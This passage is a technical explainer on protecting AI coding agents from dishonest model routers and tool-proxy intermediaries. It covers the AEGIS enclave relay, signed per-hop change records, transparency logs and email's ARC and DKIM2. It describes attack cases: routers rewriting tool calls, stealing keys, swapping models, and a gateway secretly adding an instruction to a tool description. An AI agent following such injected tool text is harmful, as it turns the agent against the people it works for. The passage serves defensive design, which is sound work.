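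AEGIS puts only the code that handles plaintext inside the enclave. Customer accounts, scheduling and billing stay outside on the operator's ordinary machine, the host, which the design assumes to be hostile. The operator and the client prepare once per release:

1. The operator publishes the source code, the build instructions and the measurement, signs them, and enters them in a public log.
2. The client, or the client's coding agent, reads the code and builds the program. If the result has the same measurement, the client pins it.

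A small program beside the agent, here called the verifier, then opens a session:

3. The verifier sends the enclave a fresh random number.
4. The enclave returns an attestation containing that number, the measurement, and a hash of the certificate for the current TLS connection.
5. The verifier checks the hardware's signature, compares all three values, and confirms that nobody has switched on debugging. Only then does it send the request and the developer's router key.
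6. The enclave passes the router key to the host, along with labels such as the model's name. The host checks the account and replies with the name of a provider and a credential for it.
7. The enclave looks up that provider's address in a table inside the measured program and forwards the request unchanged.
8. The enclave returns the response unchanged, piece by piece, and reports the token counts to the host for billing.

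The order in step 5 matters because a client that verifies a router only after using it has already given away its secrets. Checking a streamed response only at the end is also too late for a coding agent that acts on the first part. AEGIS protects each part as it arrives.

The host still picks the account and can choose among the approved destinations, of which the prototype has three. But its messages to and from the enclave consist of 18 fixed fields, none of which can hold a network address or any of the request's text. In the login-bug example, the host would see only encrypted data, so it could not change `acme/auth` to `acme/website`.

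Xie and colleagues connected AEGIS to services including OpenRouter, which is itself a router. AEGIS would deliver a request to OpenRouter intact, but its protection would end there, and OpenRouter would read the request in plaintext.

### Attacks, audits and overhead

Xie and colleagues tried the four kinds of attack from the study of 428 routers. The attacks, which range from rewriting tool calls to copying secrets, all succeeded against an ordinary router, but AEGIS blocked them all. More trials would add little, because the host has no plaintext to rewrite or copy. The result depends on the program in the enclave forwarding messages faithfully, which someone has to check by reading its code.

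The researchers therefore kept AEGIS's trusted relay small, at 851 lines of code in five files. Under a broader count, it has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the most similar open-source gateway, which also transforms messages inside its enclave. Neither AEGIS figure includes the shared enclave toolkit, the base image or the compiler, which clients must also trust.

To test whether clients could realistically audit the code, Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in a minimal version of it. Claude Code found all ten, and Codex found eight. Neither reported a fault in the clean version. One of the faults Codex missed let the host control which model the request named, so a client relying on Codex could have approved a router that switched to a cheaper model. The pilot is encouraging evidence that audits can catch ordinary mistakes, but much weaker evidence that they can catch a backdoor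 that a skilled programmer has tried to hide. The researchers don't present it as proof that an audit would be complete.

AEGIS adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay code running outside an enclave adds 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave and its checks account for about two. The delay rises to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for a four-megabyte request, and opening a session takes another 12. These measurements used a local stand-in for the provider and a separate build of the program. In tests with real providers, where a model call took about a second, all 100 requests to each of three services succeeded.

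### What AEGIS assumes

AEGIS assumes that the provider and the model are honest, so it offers no protection against poisoned tool descriptions.

It also assumes that the hardware is sound. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the key that signs attestations comes from a secret held in the machine. Anyone who extracted that secret could attest to a program that isn't running. Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels. A side channel lets an attacker infer an enclave's secrets from effects such as memory access patterns, and researchers have used side channels to break enclaves on other platforms. The prototype runs on Amazon's cloud, so a router operator would need access to Amazon's machines to attack the hardware, but the client then has to trust Amazon.

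The host can also see the size and timing of encrypted messages. Earlier research used this kind of information to reconstruct parts of AI responses, and a router's operator is unusually well placed to do the same. This leak threatens the traffic's secrecy but not its integrity.

Model providers don't have to do anything for AEGIS to work, which is an advantage over provider signatures. But router operators do have to adopt it, and an operator who sells cheap access in order to steal keys has no reason to. AEGIS will protect customers from such operators only if customers refuse to use routers without it.

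### Why an aggregator is harder to verify

AEGIS should forward messages unchanged, so Xie and colleagues could test it by sending the relay unusual messages and comparing the bytes that went in with those that came out. They point out that if attested code reshapes messages, the attestation shows only that the code ran, not that the client's exact request reached the provider. To check such code, someone also has to decide what the correct output would be.

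The team proxy's prefixes are still manageable to verify, because each name should gain the right prefix and each description and schema should stay the same. Filtering is harder to verify because the right result depends on who is asking and how the administrator has configured the proxy. If the configuration is part of the measured program, every new server or permission changes the measurement, and clients have to approve the new one. If the configuration is kept outside the program, an administrator can change what the proxy does without changing the measurement. For example, someone could turn off the forced `dry_run` argument in *mcp-proxy*, and the attestation would look the same.

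Redaction also requires a judgement about what counts as a secret. An aggregator such as Cartograph, which uses a language model to rewrite tool descriptions, has no single correct output. An attestation would still rule out a modified copy of the software, but the client could not predict from the code what text the model would write.

An aggregator that caches tool lists also needs protection against a host that restores an old copy. AEGIS avoids this risk by storing nothing between requests.

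When a path includes several enclaves, the client needs evidence about all of them. *Sharing is caring* (2026) describes MICA, a system that produces one report for a group of connected enclaves. The report includes each enclave's attestation and policy, and shows which channels between them are active. If the team proxy and the company gateway both ran under MICA, a client could check them together. A proxy that the "github" server's operator ran outside the group would not appear in the report. Xie and colleagues suggest that AEGIS could also require an approved measurement from the next router, but their prototype covers only one hop.

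### The hop list

The other approach is to record what happened to each message, whatever program handled it. The simplest record is the hop list in Gaikwad's draft. Each intermediary should add its name, mode, version and the time to a list inside the message, and the order of the entries gives the path. By the time the login-bug request reaches the "github" server, the list might look like this:

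```json
"io.modelcontextprotocol/proxy-hops": [
  { "name": "team-proxy", "mode": "forward",
    "version": "2.1", "time": "2026-12-04T09:14:02Z" },
  { "name": "company-gateway", "mode": "forward",
    "version": "5.0", "time": "2026-12-04T09:14:03Z" }
]
```

The list helps engineers find ordinary faults, because an unexpected gateway or an outdated version shows them where to look first. But it is poor evidence against a dishonest intermediary. Entries are mostly optional, self-reported and unsigned, so a dishonest gateway can leave itself out, delete the team proxy's entry, or invent a third hop to blame.

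Even honest intermediaries will sometimes be missing from a list inside the message, because the draft forbids relays and level 1 transparent intermediaries from modifying messages to add themselves. An entry with the mode "forward" also does not show whether the intermediary renamed a tool, removed one or did nothing.

### Signing each change

A stronger record would include hashes of the message before and after each change, a description of the change, and the intermediary's signature. Suppose that the "github" server publishes two tools, `create_issue` and `delete_repository`. The company gateway removes the second, and the team proxy adds a prefix to the first. With A, B and C as the hashes of the list at each stage, the agent receives these records:

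| Signer | Input | Output | Declared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "github" server | none | A | none, this is the original |
| company gateway | A | B | removed `delete_repository` |
| team proxy | B | C | added the prefix `github__` |

The agent then does the following:

1. It hashes the list it received and compares the result with C.
2. It checks that each input matches the output before it, back to A.
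3. It verifies every signature with a key it already has for that signer, and confirms that the "github" server signed A.
4. It checks that the company allows each signer to make the declared change.

In general, if *x*<sub>0</sub> is the original and *x*<sub>i</sub> is the output of hop *i*, that hop signs

⟨H(*x*<sub>i−1</sub>), H(*x*<sub>i</sub>), *t*<sub>i</sub>⟩,

where *t*<sub>i</sub> is the declared change. A proxy that merges the GitHub and Jira lists has two inputs and needs to sign both hashes, so the records form a tree instead of a chain. No intermediary can sign for an earlier party. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for networks of agents, has the same rule: each later stage may add facts about its own work but cannot issue a proof that belongs to an earlier one.

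This scheme would have exposed the hospital agent that raised the client's maximum reimbursement. The client would have signed the original amount with a key the hospital did not have, so the hospital would have had to declare the increase or break the chain.

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, describes a similar design for the path to the model. An intermediary that rewrites a request or response signs a receipt containing the two hashes and a label for the change, such as `buffer-and-collapse/v1` for turning a stream into a single message. The client can also choose which fields of its request must stay the same, for example protecting `model` and `tools` while letting a router add a tracking number. If the client protects a field it left empty, a router can't fill it in undetected.

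Verification was fast in Guan's prototype, taking a median of 0.5 milliseconds for a simple response and just under one millisecond with two receipts for request changes. Everything ran on one machine with a simulated provider, so the tests don't show whether software from different makers would compute the same hashes.

Streaming is a more serious limitation. If an intermediary rewrites a stream, the client cannot verify any part of it until the stream ends, so an agent that normally starts on the first tool call as soon as it arrives would have to wait.

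### When the declared change is false

Suppose the gateway removes `delete_repository` but also adds an instruction to the description of `create_issue`. It computes B from the altered list and declares only the removal. Every hash still matches and every signature is valid. Guan acknowledges that a valid chain doesn't show that a change was correct, reasonable or minimal.

To detect the gateway's edit, the agent has to rebuild the original list. It removes the prefix, restores `delete_repository`, and compares the hash of the result with A. The gateway's record would have to include the definition it removed. If the record contains only hashes, the agent will accept the altered list. The company would still have the gateway's signature on B, which could prove who made the edit if somebody later compared the two lists.

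The agent can't perform this check on a redacted message, because it would need the secret to rebuild the original. Even a hash can reveal a secret. If the agent has everything in a tool result except a six-digit code, it can try the one million possible codes until the hash matches. Guan warns about this kind of guessing and recommends adding a random value to requests.

The tool server could make redaction partly checkable by hashing each line separately with its own random value and signing the list of hashes. The gateway could then withhold one line and its random value, and the agent could verify all the others. The agent would know that exactly one line was missing, but not whether that line contained a password. Another option is to combine signed records with an enclave, as Guan suggests for model providers. The attestation would show which program redacted the message, and the record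 would tie that program to this message. Someone would still have to audit the program's redaction rules.

### Missing and colluding hops

| What happens | What the agent finds |
|---|---|
| The gateway changes the list and signs nothing | The proxy's input doesn't match the server's output |
| The gateway forwards the list unchanged and signs nothing | Nothing, because the hashes still match |
| The gateway changes the list, and the proxy helps by claiming that its own input was A | A mismatch if the agent can rebuild the original, otherwise nothing |
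| The router changes the list after the agent has checked it | Nothing, because only the model provider could now detect the change |

In the third case, the gateway no longer appears in the records and the proxy takes responsibility for everything. Neither can forge the server's signature on A, so an agent that can rebuild the original is still safe, however many intermediaries collude. An agent that relies on hashes alone can be deceived by any dishonest signer it accepts.

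A break in the chain also doesn't show which intermediary is at fault. If the gateway signed B but the proxy reports a different input, either record could be false. An honest proxy can protect itself by rejecting any list that doesn't match the gateway's record.

Numbering the records can reveal some deletions. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording how a person's authority passes between agents, numbers each hop and treats any gap as a violation. This catches the removal of the second of three records, but not the removal of the last, which leaves no gap.

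Getting every intermediary to sign is the harder problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that requiring every hop to sign its contribution makes it hard for anyone to deny what they did, but that the requirement can't always be enforced across mixed systems. If a single gateway renamed tools without signing the change, every honest tool list it forwarded would fail verification. The company would then have to replace the gateway or let unverified lists through.

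### What a transparency log adds

A transparency log is a public list to which entries can only be added. Its operator signs a short summary of the whole list, and can prove that the list contains a particular entry and that a newer version keeps all the earlier entries. The AEGIS verifier pins a measurement only if the log contains it. A router operator therefore can't give one customer a modified program without leaving public evidence.

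Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, draws the comparison with Certificate Transparency, which publicly logs the certificates issued to websites. Logging made issuers' misconduct detectable afterwards, though it did not make them honest.

The "github" server could log the hash of each new list of tool definitions. A new user could then compare the hash of the rebuilt list with the server's latest entry. This would help detect an altered first copy, which pinning misses, and an intermediary that delivered an outdated list. The server's developers would have to watch the log for entries they did not make.

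A log can't show whether an entry is true, so a gateway and a proxy that collude can log a false record. The log's operator could also show different versions to different people. As Xie and colleagues explain, a client can't detect this alone. Independent observers have to compare the versions they see.

Tool calls are less suitable for public logging than tool definitions and router programs. Outsiders could try to guess the contents of calls from their hashes, and the records would reveal which intermediaries a company uses. Tool definitions and router programs are often public already, so logging them usually reveals much less.

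### Mailing lists and the same problem in email

For decades, some email has passed through intermediaries that change it. A mailing list may add "[dev]" to the subject of a message and a footer to its text. Either change can break the author's DKIM signature, and the recipient's mail server may then treat a genuine message as a forgery.

The first answer was the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), which the IETF published as an experiment in July 2019. Andersen, Long and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol* as an authenticated "chain of custody". Each server that handles a message records whether the message passed its checks on arrival and signs that record. A recipient can then see that the author's signature was valid before the mailing list changed the text, but only if the recipient trusts the mailing list.

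That proviso turned out to be ARC's main weakness. Suped's *ARC is being retired* (2026) explains that ARC provides no way to judge the reputation of every intermediary on the internet and doesn't describe what an intermediary changed. In April 2026, *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) recommended that unrelated senders and receivers stop relying on ARC.

ARC has not been retired, however. According to Suped, it was still listed as experimental on 22 November, although CaptainDNS's *ARC moves to "Historic" status at the IETF* (2026) had presented the change in June as if it were under way. On 14 November, the working group's chair proposed dropping the retirement draft and returning to the question once ARC's successor was finished, with comments open until 30 November. Seth Blank, one of ARC's editors, had argued in January that ARC was clearly in use and that the group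 should collect data before retiring it.

ARC works where the recipient already knows the intermediary, and it failed where the recipient did not. Microsoft 365, for example, lets a company list the forwarders whose ARC records it trusts. A company that runs its own team proxy and gateway could likewise use signed records with a short list of keys. For someone choosing among hundreds of anonymous routers, a valid signature from an unknown router would help very little.

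### Changes that the recipient can undo

ARC's successor, DKIM2, records the changes themselves. Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, have each server sign the message as it passes through. A server that changes the message also attaches a "recipe" for recreating the previous version. If the mailing list added "[dev]" to the subject and a footer to a ten-line message, the recipe would be:

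```json
{
  "h": { "subject": [ { "d": ["Login test fails"] } ] },
  "b": [ { "c": [1, 10] } ]
}
```

The recipient's server restores the old subject, copies lines 1 to 10, and checks the result against the hashes that the author's domain signed. If the mailing list had also altered a word in line 4, the check would fail. The recipient therefore doesn't have to trust the mailing list's record of its changes.

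The same method would work for tool definitions. For `github__create_issue`, the recipe would include the original name. The method would also work with an aggregator that shortens descriptions, because the recipe could contain the missing sentences. The agent's software would rebuild and verify the full text but give the model only the short version, so the company would still save tokens. The agent could also enforce a rule that intermediaries may delete text but not add any.

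Each DKIM2 signature can also name the domain that should sign next. In our example, the gateway would name the team proxy, and a record from anyone else would break the chain.

Some changes can't be undone in email either. An intermediary must provide recipes for changes to the header, but it may declare that the message's previous text cannot be recreated. Clayton and colleagues say that a recipient might accept this from a company that provides a contracted service. For redaction, DKIM2 therefore falls back on trust in a named party, as ARC did.

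The 1 November 2026 version of DKIM2 was still a working-group draft. According to CaptainDNS's *DKIM2*, the work was about seven months behind schedule in July, but implementations in three programming languages had worked together that month.

Moccia (2026), in *A Deployment Profile for DKIM2 via Milter Interface*, proposes a simpler version of DKIM2 that operators could add to existing mail servers through their filter interface, without changing the core software. It keeps the chain of signatures mandatory but makes recipes for the message text optional. This would make DKIM2 easier to install. However, a recipient who got no recipe would again know who had handled the text but not what they had done to it.
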